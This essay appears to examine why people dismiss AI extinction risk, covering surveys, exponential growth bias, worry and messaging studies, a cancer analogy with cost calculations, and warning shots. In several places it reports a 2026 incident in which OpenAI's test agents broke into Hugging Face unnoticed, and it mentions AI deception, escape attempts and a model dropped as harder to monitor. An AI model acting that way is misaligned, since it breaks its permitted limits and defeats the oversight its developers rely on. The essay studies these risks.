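But that defence contradicts the idea that something without aims can't turn on people, because it implies that a system without aims attacked a company against the wishes of the people running the system. If the agents did have aims, AI isn't always a mere tool. Either way, at least one of the first two steps in the inference is wrong.

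The break-in is also hard to call misuse, because no criminal directed the agents and OpenAI had not meant to harm anyone. People at OpenAI were still at fault, since they designed the test and failed to contain it. Someone could therefore maintain that the danger lies in users by counting honest mistakes as misuse. But specialists at a leading AI company made these mistakes, so that view would offer little reassurance about everyone else.

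It is less clear whether ordinary rules are enough. Limited access and close monitoring are standard precautions, and better versions of them might have prevented the break-in, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But neither company noticed it at first, although AI developers should be better at monitoring their agents than almost anyone. The break-in also fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's risks arise mainly when people put it to use, because this harm came from a developer's own test. They approve of regulators focusing on how people use AI, with exceptions such as transparency requirements, but a regulator with that focus would have had little reason to inspect the test before it went wrong.

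## Competing worries and the belief that AI is not yet dangerous

In 2023, the most common reason Americans gave for rejecting the CAIS statement was that other problems matter more, according to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. About one dissenter in five said that AI was not a threat yet, and few disagreed because they see AI as a tool. Someone can give either of the first two reasons and still believe that AI will be very dangerous one day, so these reasons may explain why people who take the danger seriously feel no urgency about it.

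### The reasons dissenters gave

The researchers asked 1,101 US adults whether they agreed with the statement and had them explain their answer in their own words. One researcher sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and another checked the sorting. A comment could count under several themes, but only those the respondent stated explicitly. For example, "AI is nothing to worry about" did not count as a denial that AI could cause extinction.

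| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities are more important | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% |
| Fears about AI are science fiction | 2.9% |

At most about 14% gave reasons that resembled the tool view, and the share is lower if anyone mentioned both human control and AI's lack of ability. The percentages leave out everyone who agreed with the statement or had no view. Of all 1,101 respondents, about 11% rejected the statement and cited other priorities, and about 7% rejected it and said "not yet". Some people who agreed may have had the same reservations, but the researchers didn't analyse their comments.

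The statement prompted the comparison with other priorities by putting AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One respondent wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Rethink Priorities noted that "alongside" could mean that AI is as important as these dangers, roughly in the same class, or only among the risks society should deal with. Some dissenters may have rejected only the strongest reading. The wording doesn't fully explain the comparison, though, since many respondents brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention.

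Younger dissenters cited other priorities much more often than older dissenters did (43.3% against 27.8%). The researchers had not planned this comparison and wanted a larger study to confirm it. If the difference holds, the overall figure of 36% is probably too high for American dissenters in general, because half of those surveyed were about 30 or younger.

The most frequent pair of themes was "other priorities" and "not yet", which appeared together in 7.9% of comments. Both themes were common enough that they would overlap in 0.36 × 0.216, or 7.8%, of comments by chance. People who cited other priorities were no more likely than other dissenters to say that AI wasn't a threat yet.

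People also don't always know why they disagree. Someone who finds the idea of extinction by AI absurd might write about climate change because it sounds like a better reason. Others may have several objections and mention only one, so answering it wouldn't change their minds. The survey is better evidence of which justifications come to mind than of why people reject the statement.

### "Not yet" as an argument

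Many respondents reasoned that because AI can't cause extinction now, nobody needs to worry about it now. Rethink Priorities found this striking, but acknowledged that respondents might have been assuming more than they wrote, for instance that AI won't become dangerous soon and that people could respond quickly if it did.

The argument needs some assumption of this kind. Suppose AI will become dangerous in *D* years and adequate preparation takes *P* years. Society can safely wait *W* years before it starts only if

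*W* + *P* ≤ *D*

Saying that AI is "not yet" dangerous places the danger in the future but doesn't establish how far away it is. If preparation takes four years and the danger is ten years away, there are six years to spare. If the danger is only three years away, preparation should have begun a year ago, even though AI is harmless today.

The respondents assumed very different values of *D*. One didn't expect AI to threaten extinction within the next century, and "not yet" is a good argument on that timeline, since few preparations take so long. Another thought the concern might be justified "in a few years", which leaves enough time only if safeguards are quick to develop. A third remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that everyone was still here 39 years later. That false alarm is weak evidence about systems that nobody could build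 in 1984, although false alarms are a fair reason to distrust predictions.

Nobody knows *D*, and its average can mislead. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger is 3 years away and a 90% chance that it is 20 years away. The average is about 18 years, but if preparation takes two years, someone who waits two years before starting has a 10% chance of being too late.

The best argument for waiting is that preparation may get easier. Researchers can't easily design safeguards for systems that don't exist yet, and *P* may fall as they learn more about those systems. This justifies postponing particular measures, but not research into which measures will be necessary or how long they will take. Whether society should act before any harm is visible also depends on what it would have to give up to act early.

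The comments are from 2023, when one respondent could describe AI as just taking information and rewriting it. That description no longer fits systems like the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. People can still say that AI does not yet threaten extinction, since breaking into a company is a long way from killing everyone. But if someone said in 2023 that the danger was a few years off, about three of those years have now passed.

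### Exponential growth bias

People have to extrapolate to judge how far away a danger is, and when something keeps doubling, they tend to underestimate how fast it will grow. This is called exponential growth bias. Suppose AI systems can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. After *t* months it will be 2^(*t*/4) hours, but a person who sees the first doubling and extends it in a straight line expects only 1 + *t*/4 hours.

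| Time from start | Doubling every four months | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 year | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 years | 64 hours | 7 hours |
| 3 years | 512 hours | 10 hours |

The error is even larger when people estimate how long something will take. In this example, AI can do 64-hour tasks after two years, but a straight-line forecast says it will take 21. Suppose AI becomes dangerous once it can do 64-hour tasks, and safeguards take five years to build. Someone relying on the straight-line forecast would think society could wait 16 years before starting on them, when it should have started three years ago.

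The classic experiments used invented statistics. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* gives an index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for the years 1971 to 1975. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the best prediction for 1980 is 22,026. If the index instead starts at 22,026 and shrinks at the same rate, the best prediction for 1980 is 3. Many readers find this second prediction much easier to believe.

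In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria found that people continue such a series as if they were multiplying by a constant factor that is much too small. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* summarises their model. If the true factor is *e*^*b*, people behave as if it were *αe*^(*βb*), with *α* at or slightly above 1 and *β* typically below 0.2. In the rising index *b* is 1, so a person with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2 would multiply by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72 and would predict about 400 for 1980.

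Knowing about the bias doesn't remove it. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele told Swiss university students that a country had 974 cases of an infectious disease, growing by 26% a day, and asked how many it would have in 30 days (*Intuition and exponential growth*, 2021). The correct answer is about a million, but the median guess was 15,000. Yet 83% of these students thought that most other participants had guessed too low. A second group was told that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate, and their median guess was 256,000. People therefore seem to understand growth much better when they hear the doubling time, though two thirds of this group still guessed too low.

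Schonger and Sele also asked students how many infections the country could prevent by slowing the spread, and most greatly underestimated the number. The same mistake could make people undervalue a slowdown in AI. If each doubling in the earlier example took eight months instead of four, after two years AI would be able to do 8-hour tasks instead of 64-hour ones.

Experts in infectious disease modelling also guessed too low that month. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19* describes a survey of 18 of them on 16 and 17 March. Their combined forecast gave an 80% chance that the United States would have reported between 10,500 and 81,500 cases by 29 March, but the actual number was 139,061. These experts regularly work with exponential growth, so their error may have had other causes, such as poor data.

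Correcting the bias can make people more willing to act. Also in March 2020, *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) asked Americans to estimate the number of cases on each of the past five days. On average, they guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, underestimating growth by 46%. In another experiment, everyone learned that cases were doubling every three days and predicted the number 15 days ahead. People asked to work it out in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than people who guessed the final number directly, and were more supportive of social distancing and a lockdown.

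The same exercise might make people more worried about AI, but the effect could be smaller than it was for COVID-19. Lammers and colleagues suspected that it worked because the virus was personally relevant and constantly in the news. COVID-19 cases are also a direct measure of harm, but the length of tasks AI can do is not, so someone could extrapolate it perfectly and still not know when AI would become dangerous. Expecting growth to slow is also not always a mistake, since many processes grow exponentially at first and then level off.

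The bias may explain some "not yet" answers, but other respondents seem not to have extrapolated at all. One dismissed the danger because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take down a text message. The bias also doesn't explain AI's low rank well, because it should make people underestimate pandemics too, and more people name pandemics than AI as a likely cause of extinction. COVID-19 may have taught people how fast a virus can spread, but none of these experiments tested that.

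### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. If she is right, inflation or a war could make people less worried about AI even if they learned nothing new about it.

Research on climate change, reviewed in *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025), gives the hypothesis some support. Concern about the climate seems to have fallen in Britain and the United States during the recession after 2008. In one experiment, Europeans reminded of COVID-19 or Russian aggression became less supportive of climate policies. But an experiment in Germany found that the war in Ukraine did not make people less willing to support climate action.

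The pandemic was a better test because a large new worry arrived suddenly. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four questions, people considered climate change as serious as before. On the other, about the threat to themselves and their families, the average fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. Although Britain was still under fairly strict lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future and 33% chose COVID-19.

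Attention to climate change did fall sharply. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" dropped by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) found that Facebook users in the United States shared 80% less content about climate change as COVID-19 spread in the spring of 2020. Sharing briefly recovered that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts.

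*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured both worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry less about it. The researchers concluded that attention may be finite, but found little evidence that worry is. The study provides some of the best evidence against the hypothesis, and Weber, who originated the hypothesis, was one of the researchers.

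One worry may even add to another. Błaszczyk and Dyczek surveyed 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023 and found that people whose lives the war had changed completely were the most worried about extreme weather. Their odds of being highly worried rather than hardly worried were 2.35 times those of the people least affected by the war. The difference in the underlying shares, 56% against 44%, is less dramatic. The survey can't establish that the war caused the difference, since anxious people may report both a greater effect of the war and more worry about the weather.

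Together these studies suggest that competing problems lower AI's salience more than they lower worry about AI. American polls fit this reading, since expectations of harm from AI have grown while almost nobody calls it the country's most important problem. Polls that allow only two or three answers also limit how many problems people can name, regardless of how many worry them.

People can also deliberately set aside a chronic danger when a more pressing one appears, which *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls rational prioritisation. They can do this even if their capacity for worry isn't limited, and it describes many of the dissenters who cited other priorities. Setting AI aside is reasonable if the other danger really is closer and AI can wait, but this again relies on the assumption behind "not yet", that AI can wait.

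Some worries that seem to compete with concern about AI are partly about AI. In June 2025, respondents in five Western countries ranked AI as a problem below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In the same survey, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Someone who names unemployment as a top problem may be thinking of AI, but a pollster will count the answer under unemployment.

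### Extinction and present harms

Some critics worry about the reverse effect, that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's "AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), a University of Zurich study, tested this with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. In three experiments between February and June 2024, participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing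 various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how significant they would be, though not every experiment asked all three questions.

Headlines about existential risk from AI raised people's ratings of its capability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered the rated significance of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. The earlier drop was therefore probably a fluke, though a small effect remains possible.

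Even people who had just read about existential risk thought immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses were more likely than an existential catastrophe. They also rated the two kinds of risk as about equally significant if they happened, which is odd, because extinction would be far worse than misinformation. Perhaps most answers were near the top of the scale, leaving little room for extinction to score higher. Or perhaps people don't really picture extinction when they rate it, in which case they could think it fairly likely and still feel little urgency.

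These experiments measured what individuals thought soon after reading a few headlines. They can't rule out that existential risk takes up the limited time and attention of journalists and regulators. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and adds that funding and expertise might also be diverted.

But money and rules for addressing AI's present harms can also help with existential risk, and vice versa. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the distraction argument step by step and questions whether talk of extinction has the effects that critics attribute to it. Some critics blame such talk for hype and investment in AI, for example, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fears. The paper adds that regulating present harms may make an existential catastrophe less likely.

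### Which messages move people

Campaigners still have to decide which danger to talk about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published in November 2025, tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each of the 1,063 American respondents answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

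Messages about jobs were the most persuasive, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk were the least persuasive. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. Messages about inequality and mental health also tended to be among the least persuasive, and those about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect.

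This method produces a ranking, so it can't show whether the lowest-ranked messages would motivate anyone. Existential risk would score poorly even with a person who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages but always found the ones about jobs most compelling. The test also recorded intentions, not actions. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

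A low score might mean that people feel no urgency about extinction, or that the messages were poor. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can pull down the average. This happened with mental health, where one message was a story about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average rose to zero, the point at which people pick messages as most and least compelling equally often. But in this study the theme mattered more than the way a message presented it, so better wording alone probably wouldn't have put existential risk at the top.

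*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers three psychological reasons why extinction is a hard subject for campaigners: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The paper acknowledges that nobody has directly tested these mechanisms for AI. Avoidance of death is the least convincing, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they did better. Unfamiliarity fits the results more closely. People know what it is like to lose a job or worry about a child, and they have seen pictures of Hiroshima, but they have nothing comparable to help them imagine AI taking over.

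Search data also suggest that concrete cases attract more interest. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the CAIS statement came out but stayed rare. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news outlets covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Searches reflect curiosity rather than a desire for action, so they are only weak evidence about urgency.

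A longer and better argument might do more than a single sentence. The talk by Soares that Kestin and Soares studied in March 2026 came with a discussion of the arguments and questions about them. But nearly everyone in that audience already agreed with the CAIS statement, so the event can't show how well the argument works on people who weren't already interested. In the Zurich experiments, headlines about existential risk evidently persuaded people that the danger is greater than they thought, even if they find other dangers a better reason to act.

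The low score therefore probably reflects both a lack of urgency and a message that gave people little to picture. A better test would show each message to a separate group and count how many people signed a petition. It would also need new messages, because the original test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave campaigners a real case of AI escaping human control to describe.

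## The cancer analogy and the case for early action

One argument for acting early compares AI risk to a slow-growing cancer. A tumour can grow for years while the patient feels well, and doctors can treat it most easily during that time. A patient who waits for pain before seeing a doctor may wait too long. By the same reasoning, society should deal with AI risk now, while most people notice little wrong.

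The argument has no known originator. Maas (2023), in *AI is Like…*, collected 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, a toxin and a nuclear weapon, but no cancer or other disease. Parts of the argument are more common. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' reasoning about AI risk, found six who said that complacency and denial delay safety work and three who said that AI failures would leave no second chance. The essay *superintelligence is cancer* uses the disease to discuss power, not when to start treatment. It compares a superintelligence to a cell that becomes far more powerful than its neighbours, and points out that life still consists mostly of normal cells.

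A medical metaphor may change fewer minds than its users hope. Maas notes that in the experiment that described crime as either a beast or a virus, most people who read about a virus still favoured law-and-order policies, though by a smaller majority than those who read about a beast.

The argument has four premises:

1. The harm grows before anyone feels it.
2. People can detect it at that stage.
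3. Treatment works less well the longer they wait.
4. Treatment costs less than the risk it removes.

### Testing the premises

Pancreatic cancer fits the first premise well. Most patients have no symptoms until the tumour is large or has spread, and 88% die within five years of diagnosis, according to Freethink's *New AI predicts who is most at risk of pancreatic cancer*. AI fits less well, because companies announce their new models and anyone can see that they are becoming more capable. But people may not know how a model will behave once it has the chance to do damage, and they may not notice the damage at first, as happened at Hugging Face.

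Anyone who compares AI to a cancer assumes that it is on course for catastrophe, which is the question in dispute. Doctors diagnose a cancer before they treat it, but nobody has made an equivalent diagnosis for AI. It would be fairer to compare society to a person who feels well and may or may not be ill. That comparison supports screening, and treatment if the screening finds something.

Screening requires a test that works. Doctors trust a cancer test because they have followed thousands of people and know how many who tested positive became ill. Researchers can test whether an AI model deceives people or breaks rules, but they have no past AI catastrophes to check the results against. Such tests can still be useful. According to ITPro's *AI risk decoded*, OpenAI dropped its plans for a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model had become harder to monitor. *Stop AI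 Now* is more pessimistic about seeing danger in time. It uses Yoshua Bengio's image of AI developers racing into fog that may hide a cliff. A driver who can't see far ahead can stop in time only by going very slowly.

The third premise is true of many cancers. Surgeons can remove lung cancer at stage I or II, and the patient then has a high chance of being free of it, as the oncologist Lecia Sequist told Good Morning America. But survival figures can exaggerate the benefit of finding a cancer early. Suppose a man will die of cancer at 70 whatever doctors do. If they find it when he is 62 instead of 67, he survives for eight years after diagnosis instead of three, but he doesn't live any longer. Researchers avoid this error, called lead-time bias, by comparing death rates between people who were offered screening and people who weren't.

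No such trial is possible for AI, so the case for the third premise rests on reasoning about how control might become harder. *Big bang, low bar* quotes Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who point out that decisions about a technology today may heavily constrain later ones. For example, a government could switch off a new AI system fairly easily before banks, hospitals and armies depended on it, but would hesitate to do so afterwards.

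Some sceptics think late action would work. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* (2026) argues that AI depends on electricity, cooling, chips and networks, and that interrupting any of these would stop a hostile system in most scenarios. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie similarly argue in Noema magazine's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* that a rogue AI would have to overcome many physical limits, and that researchers would have several natural checkpoints at which to reduce the danger by solving more immediate problems.

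These arguments give good reason to doubt that one misbehaving model would be unstoppable. But before anyone can shut the model down, someone has to notice the problem and be willing to accept the resulting losses. Working at the earlier checkpoints is a form of early action, so the *Noema* essay is less opposed to the cancer analogy than it first appears.

### A worked example

Invented numbers can show how much depends on each premise. Suppose that acting against a danger costs 10, and that the danger, if it is real, will cause a loss of 1,000. Early action prevents 60% of the loss and late action prevents 20%. People who wait pay for late action only if the danger turns out to be real. If the chance of that is 10%, the expected costs are

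acting now: 10 + 0.1 × 400 = 50

waiting: 0.1 × (800 + 10) = 81

Acting now is cheaper, even though there is a 90% chance that it will turn out to have been unnecessary. More generally, let *C* be the cost of action, *L* the possible loss, and *e* and *l* the shares of the loss that early and late action prevent. The two options cost the same when the chance of danger is

*p*\* = *C* / (*C* + *L*(*e* − *l*))

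Here the break-even chance is 10/410, or about 2.4%. It is better to act early if the chance of danger is higher than this, and to wait if it is lower. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the chance of danger at 10%.

| Assumption | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 50 | 81 | 2.4% |
| Late action also prevents 60% | 50 | 41 | 100% |
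| Late action prevents nothing, so nobody pays for it | 50 | 100 | 1.7% |
| Early action prevents only 25% | 85 | 81 | 17% |
| Action costs 100, early or late | 140 | 90 | 20% |

If late action works as well as early action, waiting is better unless the danger is certain, because people who wait avoid acting needlessly if the alarm is false. The third premise is therefore the most important. A person can believe that AI may well cause a catastrophe and still reasonably prefer to wait, as long as they are confident that late action will work.

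Late action may also cost more. The Spectator Australia compares AI to an epidemic and argues that acting now would spare society more drastic measures later. If late action cost 100 and early action still cost 10, waiting would cost 90 instead of 81. In this example, the higher cost matters much less than how well late action works.

Society can also test for the danger first and act only if it finds something. A perfect test that cost 1 would reduce the expected cost to 42, since people would act early only against a real danger. An imperfect test might miss one real danger in five and raise a false alarm in one harmless case in five. People would then act early 26% of the time, at an expected cost of 2.6. Dangers the test caught would add 32 in losses, and those it missed would add 16.2, including the cost of late action. Adding 1 for the test brings the total to 51.8, slightly worse than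 acting at once without testing. A mediocre test is therefore a poor reason to wait when the possible loss is large.

### Overdiagnosis and harmful treatment

Finding a cancer early can also hurt the patient. South Korea began a national cancer screening programme in 1999, and many doctors offered an ultrasound scan of the thyroid for a small extra fee. Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014 that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses in 2011 was about 15 times the 1993 rate, while the death rate had barely changed. Most of the additional cancers would probably never have harmed anyone, yet nearly all the patients had surgery. Many then needed hormone pills for life, and about 2% were left with a paralysed vocal cord.

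Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real disease that would never have caused symptoms or death. It is hard to recognise in an individual case, because a patient who does well after surgery can easily believe the surgery saved him. It could be similarly hard to tell whether early action on AI had been needed. If governments restricted AI and no catastrophe followed, supporters could say the rules had worked and opponents could say there had never been a danger.

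The phrase "slow-moving" makes this objection more serious. Screening is most likely to find slow tumours, because they remain detectable for longer, and slow tumours are also the most likely to be harmless. Very fast tumours may appear and spread between tests. Screening helps most with cancers that would kill if untreated but grow slowly enough to be caught in time. People who call AI risk slow-moving would have to show that it belongs in this middle group.

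Doctors have responded to overdiagnosis partly by watching small tumours instead of removing them at once. The equivalent for AI would be independent safety tests, mandatory incident reporting, and plans that would let governments pause development quickly. These measures are less burdensome than stopping development, and they would be worthwhile even if the danger turned out to be small. But they work only if there is time to respond to the danger.

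Treatment can also cause harm. A pause that bound only the most careful companies might let less careful ones take the lead, and strict licensing could concentrate power in a few firms, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear. If such harms raised the cost of acting early from 10 to 100, the chance of danger would have to be at least 20% to justify it. But this is an argument against badly chosen measures, since a pause and a safety test have different side effects.

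### Sudden dangers and Collingridge's dilemma

An AI catastrophe might happen too suddenly to resemble a slow disease. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts decisive catastrophes with accumulative ones. The usual picture is of a decisive catastrophe, a sudden event often caused by a superintelligence. In an accumulative one, smaller harms build up until society can't recover. The cancer analogy fits the accumulative kind, but a decisive catastrophe would be more like a burst blood vessel in someone who had felt healthy.

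Suddenness strengthens the case for early action, because it leaves no time for late action. In the example, the break-even chance falls from 2.4% to 1.7% when late action prevents nothing. But suddenness also makes the danger harder to detect first, so society would have to rely more on precautions that need no diagnosis, just as people put on seat belts without waiting for signs of a crash.

Early action also requires knowledge that people may not have yet. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can control it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify or design controls. By the time they know, the technology is so embedded in society that control is slow and expensive.

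Cancer doctors largely escape the dilemma because they have learned from earlier patients what an untreated tumour does and which treatments help. Society has no earlier AI catastrophe to learn from. Collingridge's point therefore gives us reason to doubt that early action would prevent as much as 60% of the loss in the example. If ignorance reduced that share to 25%, waiting would be slightly better at a 10% chance of danger.

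Collingridge recommended making decisions that people could easily correct once they knew more, rather than waiting. For AI, this favours rules that expire or that regulators can easily adjust. It also favours research into the danger, since how much people know depends partly on how much they investigate. The dilemma is a better argument against permanent, detailed rules than against early action.

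### Huw Price's case for a low bar

The philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. He calls this "big bang, low bar". Emergency doctors already follow this principle when they examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts, by contrast, require strong evidence to convict and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so serious.

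Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that the rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold. Their managers first recommended a delay, but overruled them after NASA officials objected. NASA's management aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its own engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a stricter standard as a very crude upper limit, such as commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights.

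The break-even formula supports his principle. If the possible loss in the example were a million instead of a thousand, early action would be worthwhile at any chance above about 0.0025%. Price therefore thinks that people who want to set the danger aside have a much heavier burden of proof than people who want to investigate it. He applies this to experts too, including those who dismiss the danger, because they may have underestimated the chance that they are wrong.

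This is a convincing case for paying attention, which takes little effort. It is a weaker case for any particular burdensome measure, because the measure also has to reduce the danger and might carry a small chance of disaster itself. If a pause could lead to war, for example, the same low bar for concern would apply to that risk. The aviation standard is also hard to apply to AI, because airlines can calculate their accident rate from millions of flights, whereas estimates of extinction from AI rest mostly on judgement.

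### The promise of a cure for cancer

Cancer also comes into the debate literally, because delaying AI might delay medical progress. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, considers this tradeoff in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (2026). She carries a mutation that gives her a high risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and surgeons had recently removed her ovaries. She still hopes AI will be delayed, even though her former mentor Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, has predicted that very powerful AI could soon cut cancer deaths by as much as 95%.

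She doubts that a cure is close. Data on cancer come from slow experiments and clinical trials, and researchers can't experiment freely on patients, whereas an AI system can play chess against itself without limit and see the result of every move. She also thinks scientists have yet to make full use of the AI they already have, and she argues that institutions can't keep up with the risks. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, it blocked most basic biology questions for fear of bioweapons, which made the model less useful for cancer research than weaker models. Days later the government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down entirely.

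Other people think delay would do much more harm. Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026) describes the view that anyone who slows down a cancer-curing AI is in effect letting people die, and introduces Emilia Javorsky, a physician who thinks the promise of a cure is false.

Even on Amodei's figure, the comparison doesn't clearly favour speed. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so delaying a 95% reduction by one year would lead to about 9.5 million more deaths, or about 0.12% of the world's eight billion people. Counting only deaths among people now alive, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.12 percentage points, though it might not reduce the danger at all. The threshold would be higher if AI also prevented other deaths, and lower if Pierson's doubts about a quick cure are right.

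There are also options between all AI and none. In comments on *The costs of caution*, readers compare AI development to a flight with a 10% chance of a fatal crash. Many people might board for a chance of reaching a utopia, but with AI everyone has to board. Another commenter replies that society could slow the dangerous parts of AI and keep most of the benefits. The trouble with Fable 5 suggests that this would be harder if the same general model did both cancer research and work that could help someone build a weapon.

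### Rival analogies

People who compare AI to other dangers often reach different conclusions about when to act.

| Comparison | Warning before the worst harm | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-moving cancer | Few symptoms, though tests may help | Screen, then treat early |
| Tiger cub | It grows in plain sight | Give it up unless it is sure to be safe |
| Epidemic | Cases double while they are still few | Respond to growth, not to current harm |
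| Nuclear war | Perhaps only minutes | Prevent the first launch |
| Nuclear winter | Effects spread through connected systems | Make those systems more robust |
| Electricity | Decades of gradual change | Adapt rules as uses appear |

Geoffrey Hinton's tiger cub is the closest alternative to the cancer analogy. In Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (2025), he said that a cub's owner should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. Like a tumour, the cub is easier to deal with early. But its owner can see it growing and enjoys having it around, which is closer to most people's experience of AI.

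The comparison with nuclear weapons is much more common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) credits it with making ambitious proposals respectable, but points out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Governments therefore can't treat every AI system like a warhead. One speaker in *Why They Disagree* objected that the analogy encourages extreme fatalism.

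In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack (2024) prefer the analogy of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests far from any explosion. They argue that AI already disrupts society in a similarly indirect way, through disinformation, polarisation and fake media. The analogy fits the accumulative picture, but it could lead people to neglect the risk of a sudden loss of control.

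Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a comparison with electricity, which suggests that regulators will have time, but an accident in a developer's own laboratory can happen before anyone adopts the system. None of these comparisons can establish how dangerous AI is. They are more useful for identifying how much warning someone assumes there will be, which largely determines whether waiting looks reasonable.

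### Warning shots and the Lemoine effect

A patient who ignores advice may still go to the doctor when something hurts. Many people expect the same of society, and hope that a warning shot, a limited harmful event, will prompt action before a larger disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt this. In *The Lemoine Effect*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that each alarm about AI comes too early, from the most easily alarmed person. Others correctly dismiss it because the technology is still weak. By the time the technology improves, people have learned not to take that concern seriously.

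Yudkowsky and Soares named the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. They also think he was probably wrong. But in science fiction, a machine that says it has feelings makes everyone stop and think, whereas real companies responded by training and instructing their chatbots not to say such things. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same with AI deception and escape. Because the first attempts were clumsy and harmless, later and better ones may no longer seem new.

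The evidence for this is mixed. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* reports that some sceptics seemed to take extinction more seriously after Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved aggressively towards users in 2023. OpenAI called the break-in of July 2026 a "warning shot" for the company and the world, according to The Free Press Journal's *From Fiction To Fact* (2026). By mid-September, the industry's most powerful executives were publicly warning of grave danger, ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports. Yet results in the Reuters/Ipsos polls barely changed. A better test of the Lemoine effect would measure whether reactions weaken over several similar incidents in a row.

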